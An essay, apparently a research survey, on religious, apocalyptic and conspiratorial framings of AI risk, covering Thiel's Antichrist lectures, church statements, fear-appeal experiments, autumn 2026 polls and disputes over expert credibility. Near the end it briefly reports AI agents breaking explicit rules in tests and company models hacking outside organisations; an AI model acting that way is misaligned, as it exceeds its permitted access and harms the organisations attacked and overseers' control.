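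Other believers in the same prophecies think such warnings get the theology wrong. A writer in The Dallas Express objects that the Antichrist is a human being, whereas AI has no soul and cannot rebel against God. In the writer's view, a very powerful AI might become the Antichrist's tool, but the sin to worry about now is idolatry, or looking to a machine for salvation. The English biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who is further from the prophecy preachers, calls speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern in The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). He still thinks AI threatens human flourishing and urges Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibilities to it.

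Most of these warnings lead to spiritual advice rather than policy proposals. Evans's remark includes no proposal for a law, and Stone's boundaries are very vague. In CBN News' *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026), the combat veteran Ben Peterson responds to a run of technical outages by warning people not to depend too heavily on AI, which is sensible advice even for people who don't believe the end times are near. Higgins still sees a political risk for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because churches are good at organising people who have lost trust in institutions.

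Hutchinson also told Higgins that secular warnings help his own, because the more people hear others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. A scientist's statement about extinction can therefore strengthen belief in a prophecy the scientist has never considered. The agreement between the preacher and the scientist proves little, since they expect disaster for different reasons.

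### Surveillance and transhumanism

The mark of the beast is easily associated with fears about surveillance, because a government that can see every payment could also block it. LifeSiteNews, a conservative Catholic outlet, describes a "beast system", an AI that has access to intimate information about everyone and can control how they behave. The outlet says that Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel cofounded, has already built the infrastructure. Palantir does sell software to the American military and intelligence agencies, but treating those contracts as part of a plan for one false world religion is conspiratorial.

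People with quite different politics use the same imagery. A contributor to Baptist News Global, who rejects dispensationalism, the school of prophecy behind most end-times charts, sees the "spirit of the Antichrist" in the combination of new technology and authoritarian government, and names China, Russia and the Trump administration. Endtime Ministries' *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks* presents to a prophecy audience the views of John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, who fears that AI could become an instrument of manipulation and totalitarian control. That fear does not depend on biblical prophecy. The practical demand that fits the concerns of all three is a limit on what governments and their contractors may do with personal data.

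Populist writers on the American right oppose something more specific: transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, perhaps by merging with machines. Joe Allen, who covers the subject for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023. He treats transhumanism as a rival religion with rich and powerful believers. Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism at a conservative conference in September 2025. His speech reminded the editor of *First Things* of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit thinker who expected humanity to keep ascending. In *Agonistic End Times*, the editor contrasts Teilhard's optimism with the violent last days that Thiel describes.

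This group asks for something specific. In October 2025 Bannon, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. They want the ban because they think nobody knows how to control such a system, a reason that doesn't depend on beliefs about the soul.

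### Thiel's argument, step by step

Thiel cofounded PayPal and Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and has given large sums to Republican candidates. He is a Protestant who describes himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian". He set out his argument most clearly in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024.

1. **The danger is real.** Since 1945 people have been able to imagine destroying the world. Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies are dangerous.
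2. **Fear creates a demand for world government.** A 1946 film about the atomic bomb offered the choice "one world or none". More recently the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that some threats would require effective global governance.
3. **The control would have to be total.** To stop anyone anywhere from programming a dangerous AI, a government would need to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
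4. **Nobody could escape it.** A world state would have no rival to check it and no border to cross. Thiel compares it to East Germany without a way out, and expects very high taxes.
5. **A tyrant could win it by promising safety.** In Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, people are saying "peace and safety" when sudden destruction comes. Thiel calls this the Antichrist's slogan, and thinks the Antichrist would gain power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

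Thiel uses the last step to solve a puzzle in two old works of fiction. In a 1900 novella by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and in Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*, a charming humanitarian becomes ruler of the world, but neither writer explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel thinks they submit because they are terrified of something worse. He and Wolfe find the same mechanism in *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's 1980s comic, in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack on New York and the superpowers unite against the supposed invaders. The comparison is imperfect because the alien threat is a hoax, and Thiel does not say that the dangers of AI are a hoax.

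He concludes that people should fear both catastrophe and world government, but fear world government more because so few do. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to "one world or none?" because both answers are obviously bad, so people will look for a third. His third option includes continued technological progress, because without growth he expects people to fight over a fixed amount of wealth and end up with a harsher government. He also wants sceptics of globalisation to negotiate any international agreements.

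The worry about surveillance is reasonable, and Bostrom shared it. His paper on how civilisation could survive a future invention that let a small group destroy it also discusses the risk that the remedy would produce tyranny. Thiel's argument is weakest between the second step and the third. A country can require safety tests for AI models without monitoring everyone's computer use, just as it can inspect aircraft. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, with international inspectors, and it has not led to a world state. AI may be harder to police than uranium, but that would be an objection only to particular schemes for policing it.

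If people neglect the danger of world government, that is a reason to study it, but it doesn't show that world government is the more likely disaster. Thiel even allows that a world state might fail, in which case "the AI still goes mad" and Armageddon follows.

In the religious version, unlike the political one, any warning of catastrophe can look like the Antichrist's work, however good the evidence for it, because he is supposed to rise by giving such warnings. The McMartin interviewer's allegation of an operation "designed to prevent detection" was hard to test for a similar reason.

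### The San Francisco lectures

Thiel gave four lectures of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco between 15 September and 6 October 2025. The Acts 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, organised them. The audience had to keep the contents off the record, but someone leaked recordings, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) made the lectures national news.

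Thiel said in the opening lecture that an Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, but that today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Gizmodo points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

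That misdescribes at least Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. This is a drastic demand, but much narrower than stopping all science. In his reply to the Post, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, he said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations considered it incompatible with conventional belief to identify the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI.

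Thiel treated the three as people who unknowingly prepare the way for a tyrant, not as members of a secret plot. He came closer to describing a conspiracy in the third lecture, when he spoke of "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" that had grown up under cover of peace. Reason reports that he connected the mark of the beast with the loss of financial privacy through banking rules that make it hard to hide money. LifeSiteNews had seen the mark in Palantir's software. Thiel conceded that the system he was criticising had partly "co-opted" PayPal and Palantir.

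Thiel declined to offer a "systematic formula" for remedies and told the audience to think for themselves, but his lectures imply fairly clearly that governments should not join together to restrict AI, tax the rich or track their money. The magazine Reason considers the lectures surprisingly libertarian.

### Rome and the replies

Early in 2026 Thiel gave a similar private talk in Paris, where he linked the Antichrist to the "end of modernity", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. He then took the lectures to Rome. According to Limbu (2026), the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association organised the series, which began on 15 March in the Palazzo Orsini Taverna. Guests learned the address of the first lecture only that morning.

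Catholic universities linked to Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures in Rome denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Italian politicians called Thiel's ideas "scandalous" (Bove, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, 2026). Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, compared Thiel's project to a "theological regime change" (quoted in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, e-flux, 2026).

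The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro replied in more detail. He describes a table from the seminar that sorted Christianity into two columns. Thiel put the emperor Constantine, the old Latin mass, dynastic wealth and national conservatism under the *katechon*, a Greek word Paul uses for whatever holds back the man of sin. The other column held Mother Teresa, liberation theology, non-violence and a church that gives up economic power. Spadaro finds the oppositions rigid and remarks that a scheme like this makes for attractive slides. Thiel had told the Hoover Institution that Mother Teresa was the greater saint but that part of him preferred "the Christianity of Constantine".

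Other critics deny that Paul's words can support all that Thiel draws from them. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what the restraining force is. Thiel also draws on René Girard, his teacher at Stanford, who thought that the Bible exposes the violence on which societies rest. *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, argues that Girard's work cannot justify using violence to keep order.

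Some conservative Christians were friendlier to Thiel. The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026) disagreed with him on some points but refused to side with the people protesting in the street.

### What the July essay says

In July 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay in First Things, *The Pope and the Antichrist*. They say Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades before speaking plainly in old age. They also claim he suspected that the Antichrist was Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague who hoped that the world's religions could agree on a common ethic and so bring peace among nations. Thiel and Wolfe compare this "World Ethos" to the promise of peace and safety.

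The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people, and does not name a regulator. Fortune called Thiel's Antichrist "a tech and climate regulator" in its headline on the essay, but that character comes from the lectures. The printed essay is therefore much less useful to an opponent of AI laws than the coverage suggests.

*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes two criticisms that fit the lectures better. The first is that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. His financial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but he may still be right, and Lichtenberg does not doubt that the theology is sincere. The second and more serious criticism is that describing people who propose regulation as servants of the Antichrist prevents good-faith debate about whether, for example,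 a particular audit rule is well designed.

Readers of Benedict disagreed about the essay. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* says Thiel and Wolfe proved their main point with well-chosen quotations, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. In the essay's first paragraph, Thiel says he is interested in the Antichrist mostly because nobody else is talking about it. The theologian Douglas Farrow calls that untrue in *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), and Evans had been talking about the Antichrist on television.

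### Churches without an apocalypse

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out church teaching. He signed this one on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with workers and employers during the Industrial Revolution, and it applies the same tradition to AI. It is about 42,000 words long, according to Villanova University, and covers the ethics of AI, the future of work, truth and the concentration of power.

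In a passage quoted in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*, Leo writes that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. That makes people responsible, and people can change what they do, whereas no one can negotiate with a demon or a prophecy. Leo does use grand language. He called AI an "epochal turning point" when he presented the letter, as the Diocese of Hamilton reports. But he went on to name exclusion and domination, harms that a court or a trade union could address.

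RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* contrasts Leo's support for stronger regulation of AI with Thiel's fear of a "one-world, totalitarian state". But Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists subsidiarity among the principles that the letter reaffirms. Subsidiarity means that the smallest body able to solve a problem should solve it, which counts against giving a world government every decision. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the rule is fine in theory but fails for global dangers, which nobody will leave to the city of Palo Alto. So the two men have a practical disagreement, which they could argue about without mentioning the Antichrist, over how much of the control of AI has to be international.

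The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dozens of evangelical leaders signed it. They welcomed AI as a product of human creativity, rejected its use to violate human rights, and insisted that people remain morally responsible for decisions in war. They also said they did not fear the future. In 2023 the denomination passed a resolution at its annual meeting asking civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use the technology with great care.

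Two evangelical supporters of Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him in May 2025 with a request closer to the AI researchers'. They wanted America to lead in useful AI tools but not to build autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control.

Other evangelicals mainly want to use AI. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) asks how Christians can capture the technology for the glory of God and the spread of the Gospel. Bhutani (2026) visited Darrell Stetler II, a pastor in Oklahoma City who prepares his sermons with several chatbots and runs a Facebook group where 500 pastors experiment with them.

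### How many believers see AI this way?

There seems to be no good survey of how many religious people regard AI as demonic or as a sign of the end times. The evidence is mostly sermons, broadcasts and interviews, and reporters choose striking ones. Neither Hutchinson's congregation nor Stetler's Facebook group shows what most churchgoers think.

Pollsters have asked about apocalyptic beliefs and views of AI separately. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 39% of American adults believed humanity was living in the end times, rising to 63% among evangelical Protestants. Apocalyptic claims about AI therefore have a large potential audience, though people who believe the end is near may not connect it with AI.

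The Christian polling firm Barna reported in 2023 that about a fifth of American Christians thought AI was good for the church and about half disagreed. In 2025 Pew found that 73% of adults wanted AI to play no part in advising people about their faith in God. These answers show distrust of AI in religious life, but people could have many reasons for them, such as a belief that a pastor should write the sermon.

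Gallup's polls on AIDS covered both belief in divine punishment and what people wanted done. Equivalent data on AI is missing, but researchers could collect it by asking the same people whether AI is a sign of the end times and whether they want to ban it, regulate it or leave it alone.

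## Do religious or conspiratorial terms make a warning less believable?

Even a survey like that wouldn't show whether religious language had changed anyone's mind about AI, because people choose which sermons and podcasts they listen to. That would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions of the same warning. Nobody seems to have published one on the religious framing of AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on frightening health messages, apocalyptic climate news, the label "conspiracy theory" and speakers who share their audience's faith. Several found that stronger wording made little difference to belief, and a few found that the speaker mattered a good deal.

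### Fear and a way to respond

People believe bad news a little more readily than good. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, 977 adults found statements about hazards more believable than statements about benefits. The gap between the two averages was 0.58 standard deviations (*d* = 0.58), where a standard deviation is the usual spread of people's answers. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

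Fear appeals, messages that try to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat, also work on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. Those who saw the more frightening message moved towards what it recommended, with an average *d* of 0.29. This means that roughly 61% of them ended up above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

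The effect averaged 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will protect them, and 0.21 when it did not. High fear had about the same effect as moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison (the difference was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero). Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, were also more effective than messages that asked for a lasting habit.

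*Threatening communication*, a stricter analysis, includes only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Six is a small number of studies, but Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages from different studies, so something other than the efficacy statement could explain part of the gap they found. In both analyses, a threat works better when people can do something about it, though the results differ on whether fear achieves anything on its own.

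Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that frightening pictures and text did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination. Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

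Most of this research is about health, where the response is usually something one person can do. Koop could recommend condoms, and Koskinen could tell households to stock up as they would for a long weekend. Preachers who describe AI as the beast of Revelation mostly offer prayer and vigilance. A believer may consider those the most effective response, while a secular listener hears a threat with no remedy. If believing that a response works matters as much as these studies suggest, the same sermon should affect the two audiences quite differently, but that is an inference from research on smoking and vaccination, and nobody has tested it for AI.

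### Apocalyptic climate messages

The best-known evidence that apocalyptic warnings backfire comes from two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They reasoned that a dire message about global warming threatens people's belief that the world is just, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the message. In the first experiment, 97 students in California read an article that ended either with devastation or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. In the second, 45 adults unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, and then watched a frightening video. Those given the "just" sentences were afterwards more sceptical than the others, and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

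The idea is plausible and still widely quoted, but an experiment with 45 people is too small to settle it. With about 22 people in each group, it can reliably detect only an effect size of around 0.8 or larger, nearly three times the average for fear appeals. Small experiments that report an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

Later experiments have been far larger, though they tested other messages. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported a trial of eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The approach designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several led them to do less.

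*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* comes closer to isolating the effect of alarming words. Some of its 10,527 participants read that scientists agree that people are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The plain message did a lot to correct mistaken ideas about how far scientists agree (*d* = 0.47). It changed beliefs about the climate itself only slightly, by 0.06 to 0.10, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" neither helped nor hurt. However, "crisis" is milder than "Armageddon", and a sentence about what scientists think is very different from a sermon, so the result may not apply to religious warnings.

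Two other studies point to drawbacks that an average effect on belief could miss. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* trained people to recognise doom-laden headlines as manipulative. The training worked well (*d* = 0.68) and did not make them more suspicious of ordinary climate news. Whether or not they had been trained, people who saw more manipulation in the doom headlines also intended to do slightly less about the climate. Doom may put people off, but it is equally possible that people who never intended to do much are quicker to call a headline manipulative. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a preregistered experiment, letters written as if by people living in a changed climate stirred readers' emotions but did not make them more likely to act. A letter from the reader's own future child did no better than one from a stranger.

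### Does the label "conspiracy theory" discredit a claim?

The label "conspiracy theory", which politicians often use to dismiss allegations, did not make claims less believable in two experiments that the psychologist Michael Wood published in 2016. In the first, 150 people rated a list of historical and speculative claims as equally likely whether they were labelled "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article about invented allegations of political corruption, and calling these "conspiracy theories" instead of "corruption allegations" did not reduce belief in them. Wood had expected an effect, and suggested afterwards that films had made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the term for any speculation about corruption.

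Karen Douglas and colleagues found that people tend to apply the label "conspiracy theory" to claims they already disbelieve, and that the label does little to create disbelief. Critics who call warnings about AI a conspiracy theory are therefore probably expressing their own opinion more than changing anyone else's.

Wood varied only the label, whereas a speaker who uses conspiratorial framing alleges a secret plan. *Fighting fire with fire* tested a version of this with a message that presented climate conspiracy theories as the product of a plausible conspiracy. Readers became more likely to believe in conspiracies of that plausible kind, but no less likely to believe the climate conspiracy theories and no more likely to plan to cut their emissions. An ordinary warning about misinformation had much the same effect, except that it did not sway people who were already strongly inclined to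 believe in conspiracies. So alleging a plot neither discredited the message nor made it more useful, but it did spread some suspicion.

### Speakers who share a faith

Religious language can make a warning more believable to a religious audience. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale ran two experiments in 2019 with a total of 1,620 American Christians. A message that presented protecting the environment as looking after God's creation strengthened their belief that climate change is real and serious. The message seems to have worked partly by persuading them that other Christians cared about the subject.

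The benefit of religious language may disappear when people also hear the warning denied. Aaron McCright and colleagues tested a Christian stewardship message about climate change, along with appeals to health, national security and the economy. Some people in the experiment also read a denial of climate change. None of the four appeals had much effect on belief in climate change, but the denial reduced it, especially among conservatives. People usually hear warnings about AI alongside denials, so an experiment that includes a denial is more realistic than one that doesn't.

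The speaker's faith can matter even when the message contains no theology. In 2021 James Chu, Sophia Pink and Robb Willer showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of the Covid vaccines by Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health. Those who also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious trusted medical experts more and were more willing to be vaccinated than those who didn't, and the effect was strongest among the most devout. The experiment supports Koop's belief that the Southern Baptists were readier to accept medical advice from someone who shared their faith.

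A religious messenger can also lose credibility by giving an unwelcome message. Nan Li and colleagues polled Americans before and after Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. People who had heard of it were more divided along political lines than people who had not, and conservative Catholics tended to consider the pope less credible on the climate.

Goldberg and Chu recruited only Christians, so neither experiment can show whether the same cues repel secular people. Those cues, stewardship and a doctor's faith, are also very different from the mark of the beast. The findings on religion and AI are correlations. A study of Polish students cited in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that those with strong religious beliefs reported more fear of AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious members of the public were more likely to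 support regulating or banning AI that has experiences of its own, whereas more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage it.

### Unwelcome allies

Some AI researchers worry that people will be less likely to believe a sound warning if preachers or conspiracy theorists repeat it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is an obvious case, since both Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon signed it and either name could put off admirers of the other.

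There is more experimental evidence about disreputable speakers than about disreputable allies. Three of the articles that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled (by Fukada, de Hoog and colleagues, and Umeh) tested the same kind of frightening message from a more credible and a less credible source. The figures below show the effect of the fear appeal (*d*) in each case.

| Experiment | Less credible source | More credible source |
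|---|---|---|
| Fukada, no efficacy statement | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Fukada, with efficacy statement | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| de Hoog and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Umeh | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Weighted by the number of participants, these average about 0.09 for the less credible sources and 0.48 for the more credible ones. The gap is bigger than the one between messages with and without an efficacy statement. But most of it comes from Fukada's 1975 experiment with 304 female participants, and de Hoog's result goes the other way, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

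The closest evidence on how allies affect a warning comes from politics. Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that when Americans learned that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy, voters from the opposing party turned against it, while the candidate's own supporters did not become more favourable. This suggests that an unpopular ally reduces support more than a popular one increases it. But Nicholson measured support for policies, and a person could dislike sharing a cause with Bannon and still believe everything Hinton had written about the danger. Nobody appears to have tested whether people become less likely to believe a factual warning about AI when a discredited group takes it up.

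### Extinction headlines and present harms

The experiments on AI have concentrated on another question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Luccioni and LaCroix, among others, say that it does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

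The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). The evidence for an increase was weaker on a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. This result was not replicated in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Across all the groups in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

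This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, and it shows that a sober warning of extinction can be believable. But the participants came from an online panel and answered straight after reading, so the experiments cannot show the effects of years of such headlines or the effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considers political attention and judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, because concern about immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

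### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, rather than which messages they believed. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth of the six.

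Because the method ranks messages against each other, somebody who finds all 18 persuasive still has to call some of them the least compelling, so last place does not mean that a message failed. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and the same could have happened to the existential messages. The ranking also doesn't show a weakness of the jobs theme, which is that people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation.

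They explain the low score by arguing that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The first reason is doubtful because it relies on terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested that theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found that the data did not support them. The third reason does not easily explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If they are right, a documented incident with an AI agent should make a warning more believable than apocalyptic language would.

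### The polls of autumn 2026

Less than a year after Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults from September, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The figure was 70% among Kamala Harris voters and 60% among Trump voters. About 17% were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out. Another 26% thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt, which is itself a mildly conspiratorial explanation.

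CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same week, found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control.

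None of this shows which warnings caused the concern. Everyone who answered had lived through the same month, in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and candidates argued about data centres. They had also seen films, lost or feared losing work, and in some cases listened to sermons. A poll has no comparison group of people who hadn't experienced these things. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries, and then brought up *The Terminator*. A teacher in the same article worried about children, but both might have given a pollster the same answer.

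Comparing polls over time helps only a little. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, so the September warnings do not seem to have changed that view. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, so some of the concern predates the latest headlines. But the poll questions differ too much to attribute the difference between 60% and 73% to the September warnings.

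Linking answers to religion would not solve the problem either. If a poll found that people who had heard a sermon on AI were more worried than others, the sermon might have worried them, or worried people might have asked for it, as Joseph Hutchinson's congregation did.

The truck driver also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Evidence on fear appeals suggests that people who feel unable to act on a threat are the hardest to persuade with another warning, whatever terms it uses.

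### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would give everyone the same core claim and change only the frame. The claim could be that AI agents have broken explicit rules in tests and that independent auditors should check them before release. Researchers would assign each participant at random to one of five groups. Four would read a version of the claim:

- the facts and the recommendation alone;
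- the same text, with a passage on people's God-given responsibility for what they make;
- the same text, with a passage presenting AI as a sign of the last days;
- the same text, with a passage alleging that company leaders are hiding the danger as part of a secret plan.

The fifth would read nothing about AI. All four versions should describe the danger as equally severe, or the researchers couldn't separate the effect of religious language from the effect of a more dire warning. They would recruit religious and secular people in equal numbers and report their results separately. They would ask participants how likely they think the harm is, whether they support audits and how much they trust the writer, then ask again a few weeks later. A second experiment could attribute the same text to a computer scientist, a pastor or a churchgoing computer scientist.

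The sample would have to be large, because the plain climate message changed beliefs by no more than 0.10. A sensible target is therefore an effect of *d* = 0.1. Each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or roughly 1,570 people, for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether a frame's effect differs by 0.1 between religious and secular readers takes four times as many people per group, because it compares two effects, each measured on only half the people. That means about 12,500 people for the plain and end-times versions alone, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

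A further step would test the worry about allies. After the first text, everyone would read an ordinary warning by a different scientist. If people who had read the end-times or conspiratorial version believed that scientist less than people who had read the plain one, the first text's language would have made someone else's sound warning less believable. Afterwards the researchers would need to tell the fourth group that the plot was made up, since *Fighting fire with fire* shows that such messages can make people more inclined to believe in one.

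## What has happened to the standing of experts who warn about AI?

Critics have directly attacked the credibility of researchers who warn about AI. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made most of the usual charges in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the AI risk movement a cult and said that some of its experts made their living by raising alarm. He also borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are executives who want protection from new rivals.

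If enough people accept these charges, the experts lose standing, meaning that the public, courts and lawmakers no longer trust them on their own subject.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X, writing that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The thread had 169 million views within days, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said that development should slow. Their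 companies had recently reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations.

President Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls rogue AI concerns a 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump was building on a theory already popular among his Silicon Valley allies. His adviser David Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

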